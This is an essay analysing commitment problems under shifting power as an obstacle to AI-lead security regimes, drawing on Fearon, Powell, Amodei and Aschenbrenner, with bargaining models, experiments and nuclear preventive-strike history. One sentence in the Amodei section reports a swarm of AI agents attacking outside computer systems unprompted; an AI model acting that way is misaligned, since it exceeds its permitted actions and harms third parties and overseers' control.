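# Commitment problems under shifting power as an obstacle to security regimes built on an AI lead

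## Technology leads, security regimes and promises without an enforcer

A commitment problem arises when two parties both prefer a deal to a conflict, but the deal fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop them. Political scientists use the idea to explain why states sometimes fight wars that leave both worse off. Several writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that a country or coalition temporarily ahead in AI should use that time to set up lasting international security rules. Commitment problems bear on this proposal because such rules consist largely of promises, and the balance of power may shift after the parties make them.

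Here, the leader is the side now ahead in AI, and the rival is the side behind it. The rising side is about to gain relative power, and the declining side is about to lose it. The leader may be either rising or declining, since its lead can widen or the rival can catch up. A lead-based regime is a set of lasting international security rules that the leader sets up, through offers or pressure, while it is still ahead.

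### What being ahead means

There is no agreed unit for measuring a lead in AI. One can compare each side's best models, count the months the trailing side would need to catch up, or count inputs such as advanced chips, electricity, algorithms and skilled people. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner mostly counts time. He argues that a two-year lead is entirely different from a two-month lead, because only the longer one leaves room to slow down for safety work. He also thinks the algorithmic advantage of Western labs might come to be worth a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger, but that China could cancel it by stealing the algorithms. He puts China ahead on electricity, since it had built roughly as much new generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in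 total.

A country can be ahead on one measure and behind on another. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a lead covers, how large it is and how long it lasts. He also asks how a marginal advantage in the most capable models turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances count as well. The objection is fair. In international bargaining, a lead matters only so far as it changes what each side could take or keep by force, so a slightly better chatbot gives no leverage over a treaty. How long the lead lasts matters as much as how large it is.

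### Three plans for using a lead

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies seeks a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", in powerful AI. He uses that term for systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running in millions of copies. The coalition would seek this advantage by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment.

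The coalition then combines military superiority (the stick) with an offer to share the benefits of powerful AI (the carrot). It extends this offer to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Eventually its worst adversaries are isolated and find it better to take the same bargain as everyone else. They stop competing with the coalition in order to receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. He hopes that the coalition could turn its superiority into a durable advantage, but he presents the strategy as his current guess and says it would be very difficult to carry out.

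Aschenbrenner wants the bargaining with China to start later and from a stronger position. He calls an international safety treaty "fanciful" while the race is close. If a few months could decide who dominates, no agreement would hold, because each side would be tempted to race ahead and afraid that the other was doing so. He argues that the United States should therefore first build a healthy lead in the race to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Once its victory is clear, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology, and they would accept a nonproliferation regime and safety rules. One reason he gives for offering a deal even from a winning position is to avoid last-ditch military attempts to sabotage the winner.

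In a companion chapter, *The Project* (2024), he distinguishes two groups of partners. For close allies, his model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use them against each other. For a broader group that includes non-democracies, his models are Atoms for Peace, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The US-led side would commit not to use superintelligence offensively against countries in the broader group. They would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on applications with both civilian and military uses.

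In the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler expects advanced AI to arrive as many services that perform bounded tasks, rather than as a single all-purpose agent. People could apply those services to security early on, and a world prepared in this way need not be vulnerable when somebody later builds a dangerous superintelligent agent. In this account, the prepared world has a head start over later threats, without one great power necessarily having one over another. Still, somebody has to run the protective systems, and states not involved in running them would have to trust whoever does.

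Of the three, Amodei has revised his position most visibly. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he still wanted a democratic coalition to predominate in powerful AI and be able to contain autocracies as well as defend itself against them. He also called for hard limits on what democracies do with AI and for an international taboo against its worst uses. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had concluded that developers must slow down. He argued that AI had begun to accelerate its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He now proposes that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on standards and pace, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

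Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would gain time while preserving the United States' advantage, and he paired the plan with a call to sell China no powerful AI chips, as Alina Maria Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). On 6 December he wrote that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He put the chances of China joining at "very low", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026), but thought the attempt worth making. More important here, he thought it even less likely that a pause would last, as Yang Liang reported in the DoNews article *Anthropic CEO: Unless the Whole World Pauses AI Development, We Won't Stop Either* (2026).

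Aschenbrenner went into finance, and Fortune (2025) described investors who see unusual foresight in his essays and early portfolio bets. His 2024 chapters remain his statement of the bargain.

### Why a peaceful deal should always be available

All of these plans require parties to exchange promises while their relative strength is changing. Scholars of war have long asked whether such promises can hold, and James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gave the question its modern form. Fearon argued that because fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, some division of the undamaged total must leave both better off than war would. He then asked why rational leaders ever fail to agree on such a division.

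A small example using the set-up in Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows the logic. States A and B dispute a territory worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, but the war destroys a fifth of its value, so the winner gets 80. A can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 from war, and B can expect 0.4 × 80 = 32. These are their fighting values, meaning what each side can secure by force whatever the other does. They add up to 80, so peace saves 20, which is the bargaining surplus.

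Any split that gives A more than 48 and less than 68 leaves B with more than 32, so both sides prefer it to war. This is the bargaining range. Greater strength for A shifts the range but does not eliminate it. If A had a 0.9 chance of victory, its fighting value would be 72 and the range would run from 72 to 92. B would get far less than before but would still do better by conceding than by fighting.

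Now suppose that A currently holds only 30 of the 100. A would rather fight for 48 than live with 30. B can offer 48 and keep 52, which beats B's fighting value of 32 by exactly the 20 that war would have destroyed. Powell puts this generally, with the total set at 1. If A wins with probability *p* and war destroys a fraction *d*, then B must concede *p*(1 − *d*) to keep the peace. That leaves B with 1 − *p*(1 − *d*), against (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) from fighting, and the difference is always *d*. However large the concession, B prefers making it to going to war, provided that war is costly and both sides know the numbers. (The example also assumes that each side cares only about expected amounts, and that whoever decides on war bears its cost.)

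### Why bargaining fails anyway

Fearon offered three explanations: private information, inability to commit, and stakes that the parties cannot divide.

Most formal research before Powell's article focused on private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has reason to exaggerate. In a variant of the example, A's chance of winning is either 0.6 or 0.8, and only A knows which. The weaker A will settle for 48, while the stronger A will fight if offered less than 64. B can offer 64, which either type accepts, and keep 36, or it can gamble by offering 48. The gamble leaves B with 52 against the weaker A, but against the stronger A it leads to war, from which B can expect only 16. Gambling gives B more on average whenever B puts the chance of facing the stronger A below four in nine. B then has good reason to risk war, and A cannot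 remove that risk by announcing that it is strong, because a weaker A would announce the same thing.

Powell doubts that uncertainty about an opponent explains as much as researchers had hoped. If ignorance were the only obstacle to a settlement, better knowledge should make settling easier. Fighting teaches each side about the other, yet of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, seventy lasted at least five years, by which time the combatants usually understood each other well. Uncertainty about Hitler's aims shaped British decisions throughout the 1930s, but Britain came closer to war as that uncertainty fell, because it was learning that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy.

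Two sides that know everything relevant about each other can still go to war because they cannot commit to an agreement. They may find a division they both like but fail to adopt it because one of them will later have reason to break it. Fearon showed how this can happen when one side expects power to shift against it, when striking first brings a large advantage, and when the disputed object, such as strategic high ground, will strengthen its holder in the next dispute. Powell traced all three cases to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, and stated it as an inequality.

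The remaining explanation is that some stakes, such as a holy site, cannot be divided. Fearon accepted that indivisible stakes could explain war in principle, but he doubted that they often did, because states can usually link several issues or add side payments, which are things of value that persuade a party to accept a deal it would otherwise refuse. Powell objected that a deal both sides prefer to war exists even when the stakes are indivisible. Suppose that A and B both want a territory worth 100 that they cannot split, and that war gives them expected values of 48 and 32. If they instead drew lots, with a 60 per cent chance for A and 40 per cent for B, those values would rise to 60 and 40.

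Whichever side loses the draw holds nothing but can still expect a payoff from fighting, 48 for A or 32 for B. The loser would therefore gain by rejecting the result, and both sides know this before they draw. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both sides the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot ignore the ruling and go to court anyway. Indivisibility is thus a commitment problem, which leaves Powell with two rationalist explanations for war instead of three.

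Powell's argument implies that rivals could still bargain over superintelligence even if only one side can win it. Writers often treat the winner-take-all nature of the race as enough to rule out a bargain, but both sides would prefer some deals to conflict, including one in which the winner compensates the loser. However, the loser has no assurance that the winner will honor such a deal.

### Why nobody can hold states to their word

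Inside a country, a buyer and a seller who distrust each other can sign a contract, and a court backed by police can penalize whoever breaks it. States have no comparable enforcer. International relations scholars call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states, not general disorder. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction, but enforcing its judgments falls to the United Nations Security Council, where five permanent members hold a veto. When the court ruled in 1986 that the United States had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. China also holds a veto, so the Council could not enforce a ruling against either of the two countries that the AI proposals mostly concern.

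States still keep many agreements. A promise is credible if its maker will still want to keep it, or be unable to break it, when the time comes. Trading partners who expect decades of further business often meet that test, and so do armed neighbours who can punish each other. Shifting power makes the test harder to meet. Suppose A and B settle peacefully, with 55 for A and 45 for B, and B's chance of winning a war then rises from 0.4 to 0.7. B's expected gain from fighting rises from 32 to 56. B can now expect more from war than the 45 it accepted, and no authority can make it honour the old terms.

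A security regime based on a technology lead can fail if the lead either shrinks or grows. If it shrinks, the rival may reject rules that it accepted when it was weaker. If it grows, the leader may stop honouring the guarantees and sharing the benefits that persuaded the rival to sign. The question is whether a leader can turn a temporary lead into rules that both sides will still keep after the lead changes.

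## How a large, fast shift in power can defeat every peaceful deal

A side that expects to grow stronger has good reason to offer concessions to an opponent that might attack in the meantime, since a war would destroy part of what it is about to gain. But it can make only some of those concessions immediately. The rest must come later, when it will be strong enough to stop making them. Powell calculated the most that such a side can credibly offer and compared it with what the opponent could get by fighting immediately.

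### Deriving the condition

In each period, say a year, two sides divide a pie of size 1. The pie stands for whatever they are bargaining over, such as territory, revenue or influence. Both prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of a benefit of 1 received one period later. If δ is 0.9, next year's pie is worth 0.9 today and the following year's is worth 0.81. The total value today of all the pies, B, is 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.9.

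Either side can fight. The winner takes every pie from then on, but the war destroys a fraction *d* of each. A side that wins with probability *p* therefore has a fighting value of *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ). Let M1(t) be the rising side's fighting value in period t, and M2(t) the declining side's. The rising side is about to grow stronger, so M1(t + 1) is larger than M1(t).

The rising side can give away the whole of today's pie, which is worth 1. From the next period on, the two sides will again have a total of B to divide, but by then the rising side can get M1(t + 1) by fighting. It would break any promise that left it with less. At most B − M1(t + 1) is then available for the declining side, and because that comes a period later, it is worth δ[B − M1(t + 1)] today. The best credible offer is

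1 + δ[B − M1(t + 1)].

The declining side fights if M2(t) is greater than this sum. Today's pie plus the discounted value of all later ones is simply the total, so 1 + δB equals B, and the declining side fights if M2(t) > B − δM1(t + 1). Moving δM1(t + 1) to the left and M2(t) to the right, and then subtracting M1(t) from both sides, gives Powell's condition:

δM1(t + 1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)].

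The left side measures how much power shifts in one period, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. When the shift is bigger than the surplus, no peaceful deal can hold. The rising side cannot fix this by offering more, because the derivation already assumes that it gives away everything it credibly can.

### A worked example

Suppose war destroys a fifth of the pie (*d* = 0.2), δ is 0.9, and the two sides are equally strong today. In the next period, the rising side's chance of winning will go from 0.5 to 0.9 and stay there.

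The declining side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.00 from fighting now. After the shift, the rising side can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.20 from fighting, which leaves at most 2.80 for the declining side. The best credible offer today is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.80 = 3.52 to the declining side. That is 0.48 less than it expects from fighting now, so it fights.

War gives each side 4.00 and destroys the remaining 2.00. Both sides would do better by splitting every pie equally, which is worth 5.00 to each, but after the shift the rising side could get 7.20 by breaking that agreement.

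A smaller shift leaves room for peace. If the rising side's chance of winning goes up only to 0.7, its later fighting value is 5.60 and it can credibly offer 1 + 0.9 × 4.40 = 4.96, which is more than 4.00. Peace fails once that chance rises above about 0.83. The threshold is lower when war is less destructive, because avoiding war then saves less. If war destroyed only a twentieth of the pie, a rise from 0.5 to about 0.61 would be enough to cause one. "War" in the model can stand for any way of locking in a share that destroys some of the pie, including preventive action, meaning attack, sabotage or coercion that aims to stop an unfavourable shift in power before it happens. Preventive action that worked as well as war but did less damage would make peace harder to keep.

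The threshold also falls as the states become more patient. As δ approaches 1, today's pie becomes a negligible part of the total, so giving it away does little to secure peace. The condition is then that the chance of winning rises by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 0.25 when war destroys a fifth of the pie.

### Why good intentions do not help

The declining side in this example has no reason to expect an attack. It fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its opponent was stronger, as Fearon pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He illustrated this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody thought Iraq would invade the United States if it conquered Kuwait and then Saudi Arabia, but controlling so much oil would have given Iraq a great deal of leverage.

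The rising side will ask for more later because it will be able to get more, so reassurance about its motives does not change the declining side's calculation. Fearon noticed that the declining side also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than give in to larger demands, it would keep its bargaining power and would not need to attack now. But both sides know that once the shift has happened, the declining side will be better off giving in than fighting.

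The rising side can still avoid war by giving up some of its new strength. Suppose that, in the example, it could reliably hold its chance of winning at 0.8 instead of letting it reach 0.9. It could then offer up to 4.24, enough to prevent the war, and keep at least 5.76 instead of the 4.00 it expects from fighting. Fearon interpreted the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains, which reduced their reasons to attack it. Thomas Chadefaux later developed the idea into a general objection that states can bargain over power itself.

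### Uncertain shifts and unchanging rivalries

Even an uncertain shift in power can cause a war. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, proved a more general result for stochastic games, in which the players' circumstances can change from one round to the next, partly by chance. His result uses the expected future value of fighting instead of a known one. If every path that avoids waste has a point where the expected shift exceeds the surplus, then on each such path one side would do better to leave it, so no efficient equilibrium exists.

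Suppose that the jump to 0.9 in the running example either comes next period or never comes, in which case the sides stay equally strong. The declining side still fights if it thinks the probability of the jump is above five in six. At lower probabilities, the rising side can make an acceptable offer because there is a fair chance that it will still be weak enough to keep its word.

Powell found the same structure in other scholars' models of coups, civil wars and party politics. In one, a government weakened by a temporary shock faces a rebel group. The government would like to avoid a war by giving the rebels some regional control, but one year's concession is not enough to satisfy them, and the government will probably have recovered by the next year, so the rebels fight while they have the chance. The rebels are the declining side in relative terms, although the government is weak for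 now and the rebels' own strength may never have changed.

His result also explains why the prospect of punishment, which sustains many agreements between states, may not be enough when power shifts. If the sides in the example stayed equally strong forever, the best credible offer would be 1 + 0.9 × 6.00 = 6.40 against a fighting value of 4.00, and peace would be easy. In general, with constant power the left side of the condition is negative or zero, while the surplus is never negative, so the condition cannot hold. A long record of kept agreements between rivals whose relative power is stable is therefore weak evidence about what they will do when one is about to pull ahead.

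### What speed does

If the same shift takes four equal steps, the rising side's chance of winning goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and finally 0.9. With δ at 0.9, the rising side can give the declining side the whole pie for the first four periods, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44. From then on it can leave the declining side 2.80, worth 1.84 today, so it can credibly offer up to 5.28 in all. The declining side needs only 4.00, so peace can hold. The rising side would accept even the most generous version of this deal, because waiting for 7.20 is better for it than fighting at any earlier step.

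At δ = 0.99, the same four steps lead to war. The total is now 100, and the declining side's value from fighting is 40. Receiving the whole pie for four periods is worth only 3.94 to it, and the 28 that the rising side can leave it afterwards is worth 26.90 today. The offer is therefore worth about 30.8, which is less than the 40 from fighting.

A higher δ may mean that the two sides are more patient or that the steps are shorter. If the parties discount the future by a tenth each year, a δ of 0.99 corresponds to a step of about five weeks. The same shift then takes four years in the first case and under five months in the second. Before the shift is complete, the declining side can collect about 34 per cent of the total value in the first case and 4 per cent in the second. With these numbers it needs about a sixth, which would take nineteen steps, or a little under two years, to collect.

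Powell's condition, applied one period at a time, would not predict this second war, because each step raises the rising side's discounted fighting value by less than 8, well short of the surplus of 20. Applying it this way assumes that after the first step the rising side would settle for 48, the amount it could then get by fighting. But by waiting three more periods it can get 72, and that prospect is already worth about 70. So peace can fail even when the condition is not met, although meeting it guarantees failure.

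Krainin (2015) extended the theory to long-term shifts of this kind, deriving a sufficient condition for preventive war and showing that relatively slow but persistent changes in power can cause one. This connected the bargaining models to power transition theory, an older body of work on challengers catching up with a dominant state over decades. It also qualifies the usual summary that only "large and rapid" shifts are dangerous, because a series of small shifts can be as dangerous as one large one if the sides care enough about the future.

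Krainin also found that a shift may cause a war only after some delay. In the running example, suppose both sides know that the jump from 0.5 to 0.9 is still four periods away. Neither gains by fighting today, because they can share three undamaged pies first and the declining side will be just as strong afterward. The declining side attacks in the last period before the jump. Several quiet years after a shift becomes foreseeable are therefore poor evidence that the parties have solved the problem.

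### First-strike advantage as a hidden shift

Power can also shift suddenly without either side building anything. Fearon described two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeated dealings do not help, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate.

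Suppose that each side wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.3 if the other side does, and that war destroys a fifth of the pie, as before. An equal split gives each side 0.5, but attacking first gives an expected 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. No split can give both sides that much, because they would need 1.12 in total and the pie is only 1. Yet both would prefer the equal split to a war in which neither had the advantage of surprise, which would give each an expected 0.40.

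Powell explained that the shift in power here comes from the decision to wait. A side that negotiates today instead of attacking lets its opponent strike first tomorrow. This raises the opponent's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7, just as acquiring a new weapon could. For very patient sides, peace becomes impossible when striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), the same 0.25 as before.

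According to Fearon, the commitment problem arises only if attacking first improves the odds of winning. If attacking first only reduces the attacker's losses, fewer deals are better for both sides than attacking, but some remain. If offensive weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, war may even become less attractive to states that care most about survival.

He also doubted that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought it more plausible that a first-strike advantage reduces the number of acceptable deals, which makes other obstacles harder to overcome. That seems right, and it suggests that a first-strike advantage is most dangerous when power is already shifting for some other reason.

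### Bargaining over the sources of power

The shift in power can also come from the concession itself. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon suggested that Stalin's inability to credibly promise not to do so may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

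Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, showed that it can sometimes make sense to concede something that makes an opponent stronger. In his model, one state proposes a division of territory in each period, and the other accepts it or fights. The more land a state held in the previous period, the better its odds in a war. He proved that the two never fight if they can divide the land as finely as they like, neither is risk-seeking, and a small change in territory changes the odds only slightly.

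Instead, the first state uses what strategists call salami tactics. It takes a slice of land just small enough that the second state would rather lose it than go to war, and then it takes another. Suppose each state starts with half the land, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, δ is 0.9, and a war would inflict losses on the second state worth 2 out of a total value of 10. The first state can then take 2 per cent of the land in each period. If land had no effect on military strength, it could take 20 per cent at once. The second state resists much harder when its future strength is at stake, but it still loses all its land after 25 periods.

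In this model, a state can therefore disappear without a war. If a small gain in land brings a large military advantage when the two sides are nearly equal, the weaker state loses everything or almost everything. If the advantage is smaller, the concessions lead to a stable balance from almost any starting point.

War returns when a concession causes a jump in the opponent's chance of winning. A state might safely give up some lowland but not the mountain pass behind it, because holding the pass would make the opponent's attacks much more successful. Fearon found that if one side is dissatisfied with the existing division and the next concession would cause such a jump, the other side will fight rather than concede, provided that it cares enough about the future. In his model, a jump of any size can have this effect.

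Powell objected that the result rests partly on how the model treats the costs of war. The model makes them a fixed sum, which becomes trivial relative to the total benefits as the sides grow more patient. He assumed instead that war destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits. If the side that has to concede also makes the offers, it captures the whole surplus, which cushions it against losses. The jump in power then has to be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), or 0.25 in the running example, and he thought jumps that large less plausible. If the dissatisfied side makes the offers, the conceding side has no such cushion, and a small jump can still be enough.

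So it matters whether the parties can divide a concession into small pieces. Ten small transfers may be safe even when one large transfer of the same total is not, and a side with a strong bargaining position can safely give up larger pieces than a side without one.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats each side as a single actor, but the people who decide on war may gain from it even when their country does not. Powell gave the example of a government that is more likely to stay in office after winning a war than after settling. Suppose that two equally strong countries dispute a pie of size 1, and that war would again destroy a fifth of it. Each country can expect 0.40 from fighting, so either would concede up to 0.60 to avoid it. Suppose also that one government keeps nine-tenths of its country's share if it stays in office and a tenth if it loses office. If its chance of staying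 in office is 0.4 after a settlement and 0.9 after a victory, it will fight unless its country gets at least 0.78. The other country would concede at most 0.60, so no peaceful deal is possible, even though the balance of power between the two countries has not changed.

The basic model also ignores the cost of the forces that deter an attack. If the two sides together spend more on arms in every period than a war would destroy, at least one patient side would rather fight than keep paying. In 1953 Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. The cost of arms can cause war without any shift in power, so a regime that froze the balance between two heavily armed rivals would not remove this cause.

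Other simplifications probably make the model too pessimistic. In the model, one war settles everything for good, there are no allies or outside guarantors, and the rising side can offer only today's pie. In the running example, the rising side's best offer falls short by only 0.48, so it could keep the peace if it were able to pay that much more immediately.

The size of the shift is the hardest thing to establish. The model takes it as given, which Powell called a "black box" that later work would have to open. A rapid shift is harder to explain between countries than in a legislature, where a party that wins a majority gains new powers overnight. Powell had suggested in earlier work that differences in economic growth move military power too slowly to cause wars in this way, though he admitted that plausible numbers for such a simple model are very hard to find. Researchers can impose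 a shift of known size on volunteers in a laboratory, but a government has to guess whether another shift will come and how large it will be.

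## What experiments and history show about shifting power

### Bargaining games in the laboratory

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, paid students to play Fearon's version of the bargaining game. In each round, one player proposed a split of a pie worth 1, and the other accepted or refused. A refusal cost each player 0.2 and led to a lottery whose winner took the current pie and all later ones. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 in any later round, which made the proposer the rising side and the responder the declining side. Both players knew these numbers.

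After every round, a computer decided at random whether the pair would continue. Half of the 72 students played with a 0.3 chance of another round and half with a 0.7 chance. This chance acts as the discount factor, since later pies matter more when the players are more likely to reach them. At 0.7, fighting immediately is worth about 2.13 to the responder, while the whole first pie plus everything the responder can expect afterwards is worth only 1.56, so the responder should refuse any offer. At 0.3, fighting is worth 0.80, and the responder should accept any first offer above about 0.73.

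Each student played against eleven others, then repeated the series. In the second series, responders refused 63 per cent of first-round offers when the future counted for more and 51 per cent when it counted for less. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test). Among offers of 0.7 or more, where the theory predicts the sharpest contrast, the rates were 61 and 35 per cent, a gap much less likely to be due to chance. In the first series the overall refusal rates were almost identical, so the students seem to have learned the logic by playing.

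The results match the direction of the effect the theory predicts better than they match the predicted rates of refusal. In the group where the theory predicted peace, responders refused half of the offers, partly because proposers offered too little (0.63 on average). In the group where it predicted that every offer would fail, more than a third succeeded.

The design also leaves open another explanation, that students refused offers more freely in the long game because refusing cost them relatively less. A refusal cost the same 0.2 however long the game was likely to last. But the pair could expect pies worth 1.43 in total in the short game and 3.33 in the long one, so fighting cost them 28 per cent of the total in the short game and 12 per cent in the long one. This difference should not matter to perfectly rational players whose relative power is constant, but many of these students were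 refusing offers for reasons outside the theory, such as a dislike of unfair splits. A third group with constant power would have helped to settle the question.

The experiment also doesn't show whether larger shifts cause more fighting, because every pair faced the same jump from 0.3 to 0.7. Tingley listed varying the size of the shift as a next step. He also noted that Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas, working independently with a different model, had found that a longer future made conflict more likely.

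In a follow-up with a game theory class, students who had heard a lecture on repeated games made higher first offers than those who had not. They also seemed about 9 per cent more likely to refuse, though the margin of error included zero. Tingley thinks experienced officials might behave more as the theory predicts, but a government rarely has the chance to learn by going through the same shift twice.

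### Expected shifts between real states

Outside the laboratory, shifting power is hard to study mainly because leaders act on the power they expect states to have, while data sets record the power states already had. Bell and Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) therefore uses a statistical model to forecast each state's future power. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, another state became more likely to start a war against it.

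The theory predicts this pattern, and the evidence comes from real wars. However, it relies on a researcher's forecast as a proxy for what leaders believed at the time. The probability of war can also rise and still be very low, since most pairs of states are at peace in most years.

Nuclear weapons programmes allow a narrower test. They take years, rivals can often detect them before they succeed, and success would abruptly change the balance of power. Sobek, Foster and Robison reasoned that rivals therefore have time and motive to settle their grievances by force before the programme is complete. Their comparison of nuclear programmes and militarized conflicts across countries supported this.

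### Attacks on nuclear programmes

According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, states have attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. Most of these attacks came during wars that had begun for other reasons. British commandos and Allied aircraft attacked a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991.

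Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime strikes, Israel's raids on the Osiraq reactor in Iraq in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007. They evidently treated the American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 as part of a continuing conflict. The Osiraq raid killed eleven people and did not start a war. States have also captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep adversaries from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and Georgia Tech researchers have compiled a data set of such cases. At least four countries have used these methods, against nine national nuclear programmes.

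Governments have often considered a strike and then held back. Fuhrmann's history includes seven pairs of countries in which one seriously considered attacking the other's programme before it had a nuclear arsenal, and did not:

| Country considering a strike | Target | When |
|---|---|---|
| United States | China | early 1960s |
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s |
| India | Pakistan | 1982 to 1987 |
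| Pakistan | India | 1984 |
| South Korea | North Korea | 1991 |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 |

Some states have come close to attacking a rival's nuclear program. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. Kennedy's officials discussed using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against China's facilities. The Soviet Union also considered striking China in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, so the danger of attack does not end as soon as a state gets the bomb.

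*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examined cases from 1941 to 2000 to find out why some nuclear programmes provoke plans to attack them and others do not. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had a history of violent conflict with the target, when the target had an authoritarian government, or when its foreign policy interests diverged from their own. An earlier version (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) reported that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

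Officials' explanations suggest that costs did matter. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it expected the military costs to be too high, and Indian officials worried about condemnation. George W. Bush declined an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback", although he thought the mission would be easy. With so few cases, a statistical analysis can easily miss an effect that mattered in several of them, so I would not read the null result as showing that costs are irrelevant.

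The three predictors do not fit easily with the simplest version of the theory. An Algerian bomb would have caused a large shift in power against Israel, much as an Iraqi one would have. Yet Israel bombed Iraq's reactor but not Algeria's, in part because it had fought no major war with Algeria. The bargaining model can explain this, since two states with little in dispute have little to fear from each other's strength. The effect of regime type is harder to explain, because in Fearon's account the rising side's intentions should make little difference. Attackers have apparently cared a good deal about how the rising side would behave, and American presidents expressed concern that autocracies would use the bomb recklessly.

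In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran less likely than press coverage implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran and because Iran's facilities were dispersed. In June 2025, both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites. By then the most important predictor, prior conflict, had changed, because Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes in 2024. This gives some support to the predictor, but it also shows that even a correct list of risk factors is little help in predicting when an attack will happen.

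### Large shifts that passed without war

China, India, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons without a rival going to war to stop them. If large, rapid shifts in power cause wars, war should have been likely in these cases.

Defenders have several answers. A war with China or North Korea would have been so destructive that the bargaining surplus from avoiding it may have exceeded even a shift this large. States may also bargain over power itself. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) proves that in a two-period model, war never happens if the parties can freely trade the resources that determine who would win, no matter how large the coming shift. The 1994 crisis ended roughly this way, with North Korea accepting limits on its programme in exchange for reactors, though the deal was temporary. *When do power shifts lead to war* (Debs and Monteiro) argues that a state that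 expects an attack may decide not to arm unless it thinks it can arm in secret.

Each of these answers is reasonable, but together they make the theory hard to test. Nobody measured the surplus between the United States and China in 1963, so we can too easily conclude afterwards that it was large. Cases in which fear of attack kept a state from arming are also mostly hard to observe.

There may also be few cases to learn from. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe large and rapid economic shifts as "exceedingly rare", so the long record of countries growing at different rates provides little evidence about a sudden technological jump. The rarity of such shifts does not refute the theory, which concerns what happens when they occur.

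### Separating prevention from other motives

Levy, in *Preventive war*, summarizes preventive reasoning as "better now than later" and notes its role in historians' accounts of many decisions for war. Chadefaux quotes A. J. P. Taylor's stronger claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

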